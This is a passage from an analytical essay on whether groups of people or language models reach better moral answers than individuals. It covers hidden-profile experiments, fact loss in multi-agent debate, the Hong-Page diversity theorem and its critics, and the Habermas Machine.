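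Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the abstract version. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the answer Y be their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Knowing any one or two of the bits gives no information about Y, but all three together determine it.

Neither voting nor picking the best member helps with parity, because without all three facts each member can only guess, and a majority of three guesses is right half the time. This makes parity the clearest case of an answer that the group can work out but no member can find alone. But one person who had read all three facts would also know the answer, so the task needs several people to supply the facts but only one to reason from them.

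Few moral questions are this extreme. The nurse's fact and the social worker's fact each matter on their own, and the committee has to weigh them against each other.

### When everyone has the same evidence

The opposite extreme is a group whose members all have the same evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that their messages then add no information about the answer. Let S be the evidence everyone has, X₁ to X_K the evidence that only member 1 to K has, and H the full record of what the members say. I(Y; H | S) is the number of bits that H adds about the answer Y for someone who already knows S. The proof takes four steps:

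1. Each message depends only on the sender's evidence, the earlier messages and chance, where chance has no connection with the answer.
2. The whole record H therefore depends only on the members' evidence and chance.
3. Processing evidence cannot create information that it did not contain, so I(Y; H | S) ≤ I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S).
4. If the members' private evidence adds nothing to S, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is zero too.

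The result assumes that nobody brings in outside evidence during the discussion, such as by calling the laboratory. It also assumes an ideal reader who has already drawn every conclusion the evidence supports, which real reasoners haven't. In the selection task, everyone can see all four cards, yet most people miss the answer until a colleague explains it. A member of the ethics committee could likewise read the whole file and not notice that two entries contradict each other.

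Discussion can therefore help people and models of limited capacity even when it brings in no new facts, by making them do more with the evidence they have. But one reasoner could also do this by thinking for longer or trying several times. The theorem doesn't establish which method works best, so an experimenter still needs a matched baseline to find out.

### Whether an ethical outlook is information

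Suppose everyone on the committee has read the same complete file, but one member is a utilitarian and another a care ethicist. Whether their outlooks count as information depends partly on how they came to hold them. A moral realist can treat a person's considered judgment as evidence about the right answer, much as an experienced doctor's hunch is evidence about a diagnosis. If the care ethicist has looked after dying relatives and her outlook reflects what she learned, she may add something that is not in the file. But if she would have held the same outlook whatever the moral truth was, an ideal reader learns nothing about that truth from it.

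An outlook that a researcher assigns to a copy of a language model is closer to the second case. The researcher chooses it without knowing the right answer. Like any assigned role, it changes only how the copy uses the facts. The outlook can still help, because the copy may notice that nobody has asked who will look after the mother at home.

A member's outlook can also lead the group to new information. The care ethicist may be the only one who thinks to ask the mother how much she wants to know, and the mother's reply adds to the group's evidence.

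### Hidden profiles

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile experiment in 1985 with a simulated political caucus. Each member read descriptions of the candidates that left out some facts, so that the strongest candidate looked weaker than he was. Together, the members had enough information to identify him, but the groups tended to choose the candidate that most members had preferred at the start.

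The usual experiment gives every group member the facts that favour a wrong option but divides the facts that favour the right one among them. The experimenter then compares these groups with others whose members all have every fact. If only the fully informed groups choose the right option, difficulty interpreting the facts cannot explain why the others failed.

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise later research. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones and chose the right option significantly less often than groups with full information. Members were also more likely to repeat a shared fact once somebody had mentioned it, so discussion often strengthened their initial preferences.

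Even when no member is biased or secretive, a group is more likely to discuss a fact that everyone knows than one that only a single member knows, because more people can mention it. Suppose each of four members independently mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all four know will come up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. If the right answer depends on four private facts, one from each member, all four will come up in less than 1 per cent of discussions (0.3⁴).

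Language models have the same difficulty. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden profile tasks. In one, four members must choose where to send people in an emergency. Only North Hill is safe, but everyone knows that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there and that the other two places, West City and East Town, have supplies or shelter. One member knows that the river is almost up to the bridge on the way to West City, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck.

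| Per cent correct on three tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | Given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Discussion helped both people and models, but neither did nearly as well as individuals who had all the facts from the start. Across 15 models and all 65 tasks, groups with divided facts averaged 30.1 per cent, while single models with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. The best group, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67 per cent, but the same model scored 98 per cent when it had all the facts.

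These scores are weak evidence of how often real groups face this problem. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 got it right at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent with a partial set. A committee whose shared facts support the right answer would do much better without pooling anything.

### Beating a vote that is bound to fail

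The models' improvement after discussion is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when the shared facts point to a wrong answer, members who become confused and guess will score higher than before. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's second experiment shows how large this effect can be.

Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on ten equally important criteria. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy. The other six favoured the best candidate, and each copy saw only two of them. On the criteria any one copy saw, the decoy led by 6 points, but on all ten the best candidate led 38 to 32.

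Suppose the decoy scores 5 on each shared criterion and 2 on each private one, and the right candidate scores the reverse. The decoy then leads 24 to 18 on the criteria each copy starts with. Learning two more private criteria ties the candidates at 28, and only a fifth puts the right candidate ahead. Each copy starts with two private criteria, so even a complete account from one colleague would not be enough to change a careful copy's mind.

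| Method, 200 cases | Per cent correct | Tokens used per case |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 30 answers, each from a partial view | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Vote of five answers, each from a partial view | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Debate among the five copies | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Placebo debate | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | none |
| One copy given all ten criteria | 92.5 | 777 |

Debate beat both votes, including the vote of 30, which used almost as much computation. But the experimenter had made every partial view favour the decoy, so a copy that reasoned well from its own view would choose wrongly, and a larger vote would do worse. Anything that leads the copies to change their first answers will beat such a vote, so this result is not the evidence of a coordination gain that it would be in most experiments.

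The placebo debate, in which the copies read messages about other cases, led them to change their answers more often than real debate did. In a further analysis of the logs, when all five copies had named the decoy, a copy abandoned it 4.4 per cent of the time in real debate and 63 per cent of the time after placebo messages. The real messages seem to have confirmed the shared mistake more often than they corrected it. The comparison is imperfect because the placebo used 48 per cent more tokens and the same four candidate names appeared in every case. But debate also scored below random guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the copies were pooling their facts.

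The five copies could hardly have pooled their private criteria, since all five mentioned every criterion they held in only 6 per cent of cases. A smaller test with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B went even worse. It wrote 94 per cent of its text as private working that the other copies couldn't read. It got none of 50 cases right by voting or by debate, but got all 50 right when given all the criteria.

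Both models are small and the task is artificial, so more capable models may pool facts better, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on Li and colleagues' tasks. The low score is also consistent with the parity argument, which is only that the group has enough information to find the answer. The group's members still have to disclose that information and use it.

### Facts that disappear during discussion

A group can also lose facts after its members have disclosed them. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Deliberative Illusion* with a method they call DelibTrace. They took 710 ethical cases on which readers of the "Am I the Asshole?" forum disagreed, and wrote yes-or-no questions about 1,044 news articles on contested subjects. GPT-5 broke each case into separate facts and marked a fact as critical if omitting it could change how somebody judged the case. An ethical case had about 12 facts,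 of which seven or eight were critical.

The researchers then gave each model a partial set of facts and a side to start on, and told it to mention all its facts in its opening message. The models followed this instruction almost perfectly. Over the next three rounds, each model read other members' latest messages and wrote a new paragraph with its updated view. A critical fact counted as surviving if at least one member's latest message still contained it.

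| Critical facts lost after three rounds (%) | Ethical cases | News cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 | 23 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22 | 28 |

In these groups, every member could read what all the others wrote. Wan and colleagues report losses ranging from 22 to 72 per cent when they also count groups whose members could read only what some of the others wrote.

In one ethical case, a woman has repeatedly reminded her boyfriend to renew his passport before a holiday they have paid for. She plans to stop reminding him and to go alone if he misses the deadline. The first response from one copy of GPT-4.1 included the facts that the passport had been out of date since May 2018 and that the couple had argued about it. Two rounds later, its response included neither fact and said that "relationships ideally balance support with accountability", which applies to almost any couple.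 On average, the facts that remained were more abstract than those that disappeared.

Repeated rewriting causes some of this loss. When copies of GPT-4.1 revised their own messages about the news cases without reading anyone else's, they lost about 19 per cent of the critical facts, compared with 68 per cent in discussion. Reading other members' views clearly made the loss worse, but the way the experiment passes messages on may also have contributed. After the opening message, a model receives its own and the other members' last paragraphs, but not its original list of facts. If every member leaves out a fact in the same round, none of them can recover it, whereas a hospital committee with the case file in front of it could look the fact up again.

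Wan and colleagues also report that individual members lost 61 to 85 per cent of their own critical facts, but this measure is misleading. It divides the number of facts that appear in both a member's original set and its message by the number that appear in either. A member who keeps all four of its facts and adds four from its colleagues scores 50 per cent, as if it had lost half of its own. The measure for the whole group is better because learning from a colleague doesn't lower it.

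One advantage of counting facts is that nobody needs to know who was in the wrong. But it still requires moral judgment, because someone has to decide which facts are critical, and a utilitarian and a deontologist might choose differently. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's choices about 77 per cent of the time. Losing facts isn't always bad, since any useful summary leaves something out. In 65 per cent of ethical cases, GPT-5 judged that the facts surviving anywhere in the group would seriously mislead a reader, but it had also written the list of facts and decided which ones survived.

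### Convergence and its causes

As the groups lost facts, their members moved towards the same verdict. Wan and colleagues call this a deliberative illusion, because growing agreement looks like progress even though it rests on less evidence. They found that telling the models to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly affected how many facts the groups kept.

They suggest that groups converge on the answer the underlying model already tended to give. When they asked the model directly, its answer matched the group's majority in 59 to 76 per cent of cases. But they had given the model the full description of the case. A group that had pooled its facts perfectly would probably have given the same answer, so a high match could be a sign of success. A researcher could test this by also asking the model the question with the critical facts removed, then comparing both answers to see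 which one the group's verdict matched more often.

Groups of different models seem to lose facts more slowly, but most of the difference probably comes from which models they include. On the news cases, groups combining GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 per cent of the critical facts, while groups combining three versions of GPT kept 36 per cent. When each model talked only to copies of itself, in groups where everyone read everyone, GPT-4.1 kept 32 per cent, Gemini 65 and Qwen 72, an average of 56. The mixed groups did only slightly better than that average and worse than groups of only Gemini or only Qwen.

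Wan and colleagues tested whether the loss of facts leads to wrong verdicts. They selected 100 forum cases on which people largely agreed and a single model with the full description had given the accepted answer. Groups with the facts split among their members got 19.2 per cent of these wrong. Because the cases were chosen so that the single model scored 100 per cent, a group could at best tie with it.

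Some of the 19.2 per cent may also have causes other than lost facts. A model that was right once may be wrong on a second attempt, and the researchers made half-informed models defend an assigned side before they could switch sides. A fair test would include cases that the single model got wrong, and would also run the same groups with the complete list of facts available throughout.

### Getting facts out and keeping them

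These experiments suggest that a group needs a way to draw out private facts if its members never mention them, and a record if members mention facts but later drop them. Wan and colleagues propose shared ledgers of evidence, explicit tracking of caveats, and checks before a group settles on a verdict, but they did not test any of these.

Li and colleagues tested three related procedures on 18 of their hidden profile tasks. In the first, an extra model acted as a secretary and summarised everything the members had disclosed so far. In the second, members spent two rounds each sharing one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. They then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. In the third, each member had to state all its facts at the start.

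| Per cent correct | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4 | 17 |
| Secretary's summaries | 24 | 71 |
| Exchange of facts, then a decision | 80 | 73 |
| All facts stated at the start | 93 | 98 |

The scores in the last row are strong evidence that these models can use one another's facts once they have them, since guessing would not produce such scores. The secretary is the closest test of a shared record, and it helped Gemini far more than GPT-4.1. It can record only what somebody has said, so it doesn't help with facts that a model doesn't share. The exchange procedure comes closest to tracking caveats because it has the models state their remaining uncertainty, but it changes several things at once, so we can't tell which one helped.

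Asking for openness worked less well. On three tasks, telling copies of GPT-4.1 to share all their information raised their score from 23 to 47 per cent, and telling them that they had different information raised it to 37. Making one of four members argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score to 49 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31. A devil's advocate can therefore do a lot of harm in a group that was already sharing information well.

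Babu and colleagues use a more elaborate remedy, a controller that directs the conversation without answering the question itself. After each message, it estimates how uncertain and divided the members are and whether they are repeating themselves. It then asks someone to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact. It asks whoever has spoken least for new facts, assuming that this member has the most left to share. They report that the controller beat fixed and unstructured discussion on hidden profile tasks with 12 models.

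The controller's statistical guarantee covers its own score for the state of the discussion, not whether the group's answer is right. The controller also tries out the alternative moves before choosing one, and every member updates its view each time, so a fair baseline would need a similar amount of extra computation.

All these procedures are easier to use in an experiment than in a hospital. A model in a hidden profile task has a short list of facts and can recite it, but the nurse knows thousands of things about the ward and may not realise that the mother's questions are relevant. A limit of one or two facts per round suits tasks with a few decisive clues, but it could leave out most of what matters in a moral case.

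A record can preserve false claims as well as true ones. Wan and colleagues gave one member of each news group a plausible falsehood in place of its share of the facts, and the falsehood appeared in 58.9 per cent of the groups' final answers. GPT-4.1 had recognised every one of these falsehoods when it could read the full article. In discussion, a false claim that only one member makes looks like a fact that only one member knows. A ledger should therefore list who supplied each claim and how they know it, so that the committee can check with the nurse before relying on what she heard.

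## Composing an answer that no member began with

A committee can pool all its facts, check who supplied them and still lack a good answer. If every member has overlooked the best option, voting and selection won't help, because both can only return an answer that somebody has already given, so someone has to compose a new one. The best-known argument that groups do this well comes from a mathematical model in which no member sees the whole route to the best answer, and each only has to get a little further than the last.

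### Continuing where someone else is stuck

Lu Hong and Scott Page set out the model in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). As *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains, each problem-solver in it has a way of representing the possible answers and a method of searching through them. A group works like this:

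1. One solver starts from some answer and moves to better ones until its method finds no further improvement.
2. Another solver, with a different method, starts from the answer where the first one stopped and tries to improve on it.
3. The solvers keep taking turns until none of them can find anything better.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four possible answers and three solvers. The table shows where each solver stops when it works alone.

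| Starting answer (value) | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.50) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1.00) | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

No solver can get from a to d alone, but together they can. Solver 1 moves from a to b, Solver 2 from b to c, and Solver 1 from c to d. The group reaches the best answer from every starting point, so its average is 1.

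Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 answers arranged in a ring. Each solver has a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which allows 6,840 solvers. A solver with the list 12, 4, 13 checks the answer 12 places ahead and moves there if that answer is better. It then tries 4 places ahead, then 13, then 12 again, and stops after three failures in a row. Ten solvers picked at random did better together than the ten solvers with the highest individual averages.

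Hong and Page summarized their finding as "diversity trumps ability". The usual explanation is that the best solvers search in similar ways and therefore get stuck in the same places. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, a varied group searches in more directions, many of them useless, but its members are less likely to all get stuck in the same place.

### The theorem's conditions

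Alongside the simulation, Hong and Page proved a theorem. Let V(x) be the value of answer x, let x* be the best answer, and let φ(x) be the answer at which a solver φ stops if it starts from x. There are finitely many answers and kinds of solver, and the theorem needs six conditions:

- All the solvers use the same V, and x* is the only answer with the highest value.
- No solver ever makes an answer worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and a second attempt by the same solver changes nothing, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
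- Every solver fails to reach x* from at least one starting point.
- For every answer except x*, at least one solver moves away from it.
- One solver has a higher average than all the others.
- No two answers have the same value.

The original statement of the theorem lacked the last condition. The mathematician Abigail Thompson added it in 2014 after finding a case in which the theorem fails without it. In that case, described in her paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, two middling answers are equally good, and the solvers who can move at all only move from one to the other.

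The theorem then assumes that solvers are drawn at random, with repeats allowed and every kind of solver having some chance of selection. With probability one, there are group sizes N₁ and N such that N₁ solvers drawn at random outperform the N₁ best solvers from a separate draw of N.

In the proof, some solver can strictly improve on any answer other than x*, and there are only finitely many answers, so a group containing every kind of solver always reaches x*. A large enough random draw will contain every kind. If the pool of N solvers is much larger still, its N₁ best members will all be copies of the single best solver. A second attempt by the same solver changes nothing, so these copies do no better than the best solver alone, which fails to reach x* from at least one starting point.

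Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, each assigned to one face of a die. Fifty rolls include all six solvers about 99.9 per cent of the time. In 10,000 further rolls, the best solver comes up far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of it and do no better than one copy.

### The critics and the replies

Thompson's main objection to Hong and Page's theorem is that it is trivial. It assumes that the whole group always succeeds and that no single member always does, then concludes that the group outperforms its best member. A defender can rightly reply that every theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises, but Condorcet's theorem at least gives a formula for how accuracy changes with each extra voter. Hong and Page's proves only that there is some pair of group sizes for which its result holds.

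Hong and Page describe an employer choosing between the 20 applicants with the highest scores and 20 picked at random from 1,000. The more damaging objection is Romaniega's point that their proof in effect compares a group containing everyone it needs, usually including the best solver, with the best solver alone. The proof doesn't show how 20 different people with high scores would do. The assumption about copies is also strange for people, since two equally clever colleagues would normally divide the work instead of repeating it.

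In Romaniega's four-answer example, Solvers 2 and 3 together outperform Solver 1, the best individual solver. They reach c from a, b or c, so they average 0.81, compared with Solver 1's 0.75, although they never find d unless they start there. Romaniega therefore goes too far when he says that a group without Solver 1 cannot outperform it in this example.

He also proves an opposing theorem, in which solvers can reach deadlock and the group chosen for ability beats the more varied one. He uses it to show how much the result depends on the choice of assumptions, and does not claim that it describes society either.

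The simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so it is separate evidence. Thompson notes that every solver will get stuck at the second-best answer unless the best one is within the next 20 places, which has about a 1 per cent chance of happening on a random ring of 2,000. She reproduced Hong and Page's result but credited it to randomness, which often improves computer algorithms. Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares two lists position by position. Her ten random solvers scored 131 out of a possible 135, and the ten best scored 120. She argued that if diversity were the cause, groups with the maximum score should do better still, but they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

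The weak point in this argument is its measure of diversity, which treats the lists 10, 6, 17 and 17, 10, 6 as completely different even though they contain the same three step lengths. The contrast between Thompson's groups is much clearer if we count the different step lengths each group used. The best solvers used 10 and the random ones used 19, while a typical random ten would use about 16. Ten solvers can get the maximum diversity score of 135 while using only ten step lengths between them, so her maximally diverse groups may not have been very diverse in the way that matters. Daniel Singer defended Hong and Page along these lines in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), using a measure of how much a group covers as a whole.

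Another reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity but accepts that her discussion of randomisation is valuable. Its dismissal of the mathematical criticisms is too harsh, because she found a real counterexample. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication, concludes more cautiously that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models do not provide reliable evidence of when.

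Much depends on the kind of problem. The answers in the simulation have random values, so a solver can't use the value of one answer to predict the values of similar ones. In later simulations where similar answers have similar values, groups of the best performers have tended to do better. Moral problems are probably of both kinds. Telling a patient slightly more or less about her prognosis may make little difference, but adding one name to a letter can turn a considerate warning into a betrayal.

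Even where taking turns works, it should be compared with a simpler method, where everyone works alone and the group keeps the best result. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) made this comparison in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, using simulations and human volunteers. Which method did better depended on the complexity of the problem and on one aspect of the solvers' skill, how much freedom they had to change a solution.

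### From problem-solving to democracy

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses Hong and Page's result to argue for democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). Nobody can predict what problems a country will face, so nobody can tell whose way of thinking it will need. She argues that the easiest way to include many ways of thinking is to include many people on equal terms, so a large, inclusive assembly will usually make better decisions than a small group of experts. She calls this extension "Numbers Trump Ability", and it leads her to favour choosing representatives by lot.

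Romaniega objects that Landemore treats some of the theorem's assumptions as if they were discoveries. Landemore finds it remarkable that a random group can do better than "a bunch of Einsteins", but the theorem assumes that any number of Einsteins do no better than one. In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, Barrett (2025) nevertheless thinks that critics have been wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. Landemore has since qualified her position. In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, a systematic review of the models, Landemore and Sakai (2024) conclude that the results generally support inclusive deliberation, but also a role for experts in some contexts.

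*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that the theorem does not apply to a vote between two options. Suppose the only answers are x* and a worse answer y. The theorem requires every solver to fail from some starting point. None can fail from x*, so every solver must stay at y. But the theorem also requires at least one solver to move away from y, which is a contradiction. The theorem therefore does not cover a committee that can only answer "tell her" or "don't tell her". *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* (2026) studies such cases using a different framework, built around sources of evidence.

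### A shared measure of moral quality

All the solvers in the model agree about which of two answers is better and differ only in how they search for better ones. A utilitarian and a deontologist judge answers by different standards, so a change that one considers an improvement may make the answer worse in the other's view.

A moral realist can say that V is the true moral value of each answer, whatever the members think. But the theorem also requires that no solver makes an answer worse, so every change a member proposes would have to be a real moral improvement. If a utilitarian proposes deceiving the mother to spare her distress, and a deontologist proposes undoing this, at least one of them is breaking the condition. A constructivist could take V to be the ranking that a fair procedure would produce, but the members would need to know that ranking before they could follow it. For an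 expressivist, choosing V means endorsing somebody's attitudes, and the committee is arguing about whose to endorse.

The ban on ties is also a problem. If conflicting moral views can be equally justified, as Scanlon allows, two answers based on them might be equally good. Thompson's counterexample shows how a group can then keep cycling between such answers without settling on one.

The model does apply when members correct false beliefs, oversights and inconsistencies, because people with different principles can agree that these are mistakes. Members can take turns fixing one another's drafts without agreeing on a complete measure of moral quality, but they can't use the model to settle a conflict between principles.

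### Warning a relative about an inherited disease

Suppose a man learns that he has Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. His sister has a one in two chance of having it too, and if she does, regular screening would make her much less likely to die of the cancer. He refuses to tell her and forbids his doctors to. Three members of the hospital's ethics committee think the doctors should warn her anyway, and two think they must keep his confidence.

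The committee first tries an average. The members rate how much the doctors should disclose, from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything), and give 10, 9, 8, 1 and 0. The mean is 5.6, which doesn't correspond to anything a doctor can do. A majority vote produces an instruction to warn the sister and say why, but it doesn't address the two dissenters' objection.

The members then look for a compromise between the two sides. The doctors could call the sister and tell her only to ask her brother about his health. This breaks his confidence without telling her which test she needs, so both sides still have reason to object.

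A fourth answer starts from each side's main objection. One side objects to the doctors revealing what the man told them in confidence, and the other objects to leaving his sister in danger. If he approves the wording, the hospital could send her a letter saying that she may have inherited a higher risk of bowel cancer and can be tested. The letter would not name him or say how the hospital knows.

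| Invented ratings, 0 to 10 | Members who would keep his confidence | Members who would warn her |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 9 | 1 |
| Warn her and name him | 1 | 8 |
| Tell her to ask her brother | 3 | 3 |
| Send the letter he approves | 8 | 7 |

The letter is nobody's favourite answer, but both sides find it nearly as good as their favourite. This example also shows why Hong and Page's procedure needs a shared value function, V. If the committee starts from saying nothing and accepts only changes that both sides consider improvements, it will never reach the letter, because one side's rating would fall from 9 to 8.

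Whether the letter would work depends on facts as much as on moral imagination. The man may well agree to it if his only objection is to his sister knowing he is ill, but he may not if he has quarrelled with her and wants no part in helping her. If he is her only close relative, she will probably guess who the letter is about. Someone has to ask him why he objects, so some of the gain may come from new information rather than from combining two outlooks.

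The letter also does not settle the committee's original question of whether doctors may ever break a patient's confidence to protect a relative. If the patient refuses to approve any wording, the members disagree as they did before.

### A parliament of moral theories

Philosophers have proposed a procedure that would favour answers like the letter. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, develops Nick Bostrom's idea for someone unsure which moral theory is true. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. Before voting, the delegates bargain, and may give way on issues that matter less under their theory in return for support on issues that matter more.

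The voting rule strongly affects the bargaining. Under proportional chances voting, an option with 60 per cent of the votes has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Suppose that 60 per cent of the delegates would warn the sister, 40 per cent would keep her brother's confidence, and both groups rate the options as in the table. If they fail to agree, the delegates who would warn her can expect a result worth 5.2 to them (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1), and the others can expect one worth 4.2 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9). The letter is worth 7 to the first group and 8 to the second, so both do better by agreeing on it.

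Under ordinary majority rule, the larger group could vote to name him and get a result worth 8, so on this issue alone it would have no reason to accept the letter.

This calculation never compares one group's ratings with the other's. This is useful because nobody knows whether a utilitarian's 7 is worth the same as a deontologist's. The parliament gives the delegates a reason to look for an answer like the letter, but it does not guarantee that anyone will think of it. Newberry and Ord argue for their proposal on philosophical grounds and did not test it experimentally, so there is no baseline to compare it with.

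### Procedures for language models

In *PRISM*, Diamond (2025) proposes a procedure for language models that combines seven "basis worldviews", ranging from an instinctive concern with survival to more reflective outlooks. In five phases, the model answers from each worldview, combines the answers, looks for remaining conflicts, tries to mediate them, and writes a final answer. Diamond hopes that the seven worldviews cover all human moral thinking, though he calls this a hypothesis.

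PRISM's way of balancing the worldviews is based on Pareto optimality, an idea from economics. An answer is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better by one worldview's standards without being worse by another's. This is a weak test of a synthesis. In the inherited-disease case, it rules out only the telephone call, which both sides rate below the letter. Saying nothing, naming the brother and sending the letter are all Pareto optimal, so the procedure needs another standard of balance to choose between them, and choosing that standard is itself a moral decision.

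Diamond's evidence is a set of outputs from a working prototype on topics such as vaccine mandates and workplace automation, along with some comparison outputs. These examples show what PRISM produces, but they can't establish how often its answers are better than a plain answer from the same model, or than an answer from a model given the same amount of computation but no worldviews.

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, argue that debate between models is most valuable on contestable questions, where a better argument could in principle defeat any position. In their system, CHAL, each model keeps a structured record of its claims and the definitions, assumptions and evidence that support them. Each item has a strength between 0 and 1, and no claim may be stronger than its weakest support. When a model lowers the strength of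 an assumption in response to criticism, every claim that depends on it weakens too.

A model tries to raise the strength of its overall thesis, which by default is

thesis strength = average strength of its claims × n/(n + 1)

where n is the number of claims. This rewards broad positions. A thesis resting on one excellent claim of strength 0.9 scores 0.45, but one with six mediocre claims of 0.6 scores 0.51. In ethics this could be a serious mistake, because one decisive reason, such as the sister's risk of dying, may deserve more weight than six minor ones. A model could raise its score just by adding points to its list, which is the same problem that expert rubrics have with long answers.

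Giovannelli and Kent compared different settings of their own system. They report that varied councils refined the beliefs of all their members, but also that the values assigned to the adjudicating model determined the overall direction of the debate. They measured how positions moved but didn't test whether they improved. If a utilitarian adjudicator leads the council to one conclusion and a deontological adjudicator to another, the composed answer may mostly reflect the views of whoever chose the adjudicator.

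### Dividing scarce resources

The clearest claim that two models can reach a moral answer neither could reach alone comes from an experiment on hospital triage. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language models negotiate how to allocate limited intensive care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and surgery among eight patients. One model could consult documents on an assigned framework, such as utilitarianism, care ethics or Rawls's theory of justice. The other either had no assigned ethics or was told to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. They exchanged proposals and reasons for three rounds.

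The researchers scored the allocations on six measures of fairness, one for each framework, and compared them with the allocations each model made alone and with those negotiated by two models that had no assigned ethics. They report that joint allocations could meet fairness criteria that neither model would have met alone. The model with an assigned framework moderated the biased model's proposals but did not fully convert that model to its framework. It also did not consistently follow the framework itself, so the negotiation did not fully represent the assigned outlooks.

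Averaging could produce the same kind of improvement without any argument between the models. Suppose one model would give three patients 40, 20 and 0 doses of a drug, and the other would give them 0, 20 and 40. The average gives each patient 20, which is more equal than either proposal and much better for whoever is worst off. A better baseline would therefore be the average of the two models' first proposals. Allocating intensive care beds would be a harder test, because a bed can't be divided between patients.

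Chaki and colleagues take Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to imply that no debate can guarantee a collectively fair outcome. Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. His theorem excludes comparisons of how much different people gain, but several of the experiment's fairness measures depend on them, so the theorem is a poor explanation for a failure to agree on a fair division.

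### The Habermas Machine

The largest test of composed answers with people used a language model as a mediator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a system they call the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups on contested political and social questions:

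1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several statements that the group might share.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner.
4. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The system drafts revised statements in the light of the criticisms and chooses among them in the same way.

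The members never talk to one another. The machine has roughly the role that Mill gave to the calm bystander who hears both sides.

The research involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, 439 of whom took part in the comparison with human mediators. These participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over the roughly 50 per cent expected if the machine were no better than the mediators. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The researchers had assigned other participants, not professionals, to mediate, so an experienced mediator might have done better.

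Members' views tended to move closer together during the exercise. The revised statements reflected dissenters' criticisms while keeping the majority's position, which suggests that the machine did more than summarise the most popular opinion. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population. That replication came from the same team and the same country, so it provides little evidence about professional mediators or less familiar moral disputes.

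These experiments measured endorsement. The system chooses statements by predicting which ones members will rank highly, so high ratings mean that it is good at this task, but they are not evidence that the statements are correct. In the inherited-disease case, everybody might endorse "the hospital should respect the patient's wishes while taking his sister's health seriously", and the doctors would still not know what to do. A group could also agree on a specific but mistaken policy because all its members share a false belief about the disease.

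Endorsement still has some value as evidence. If people with opposing views accept a statement after criticising it, the statement has probably avoided the most obvious objections from each side. For a constructivist, acceptance under sufficiently fair conditions may also be part of what makes a principle correct.

### A test for emergent insight

To show that a group has reached a moral insight together, and not merely assembled a popular answer, a researcher would need three results:

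- The conclusion is absent from all the members' independent first answers.
- The members still accept it when someone questions them separately.
- One reasoner with the same facts and an equal amount of computation does not find it.

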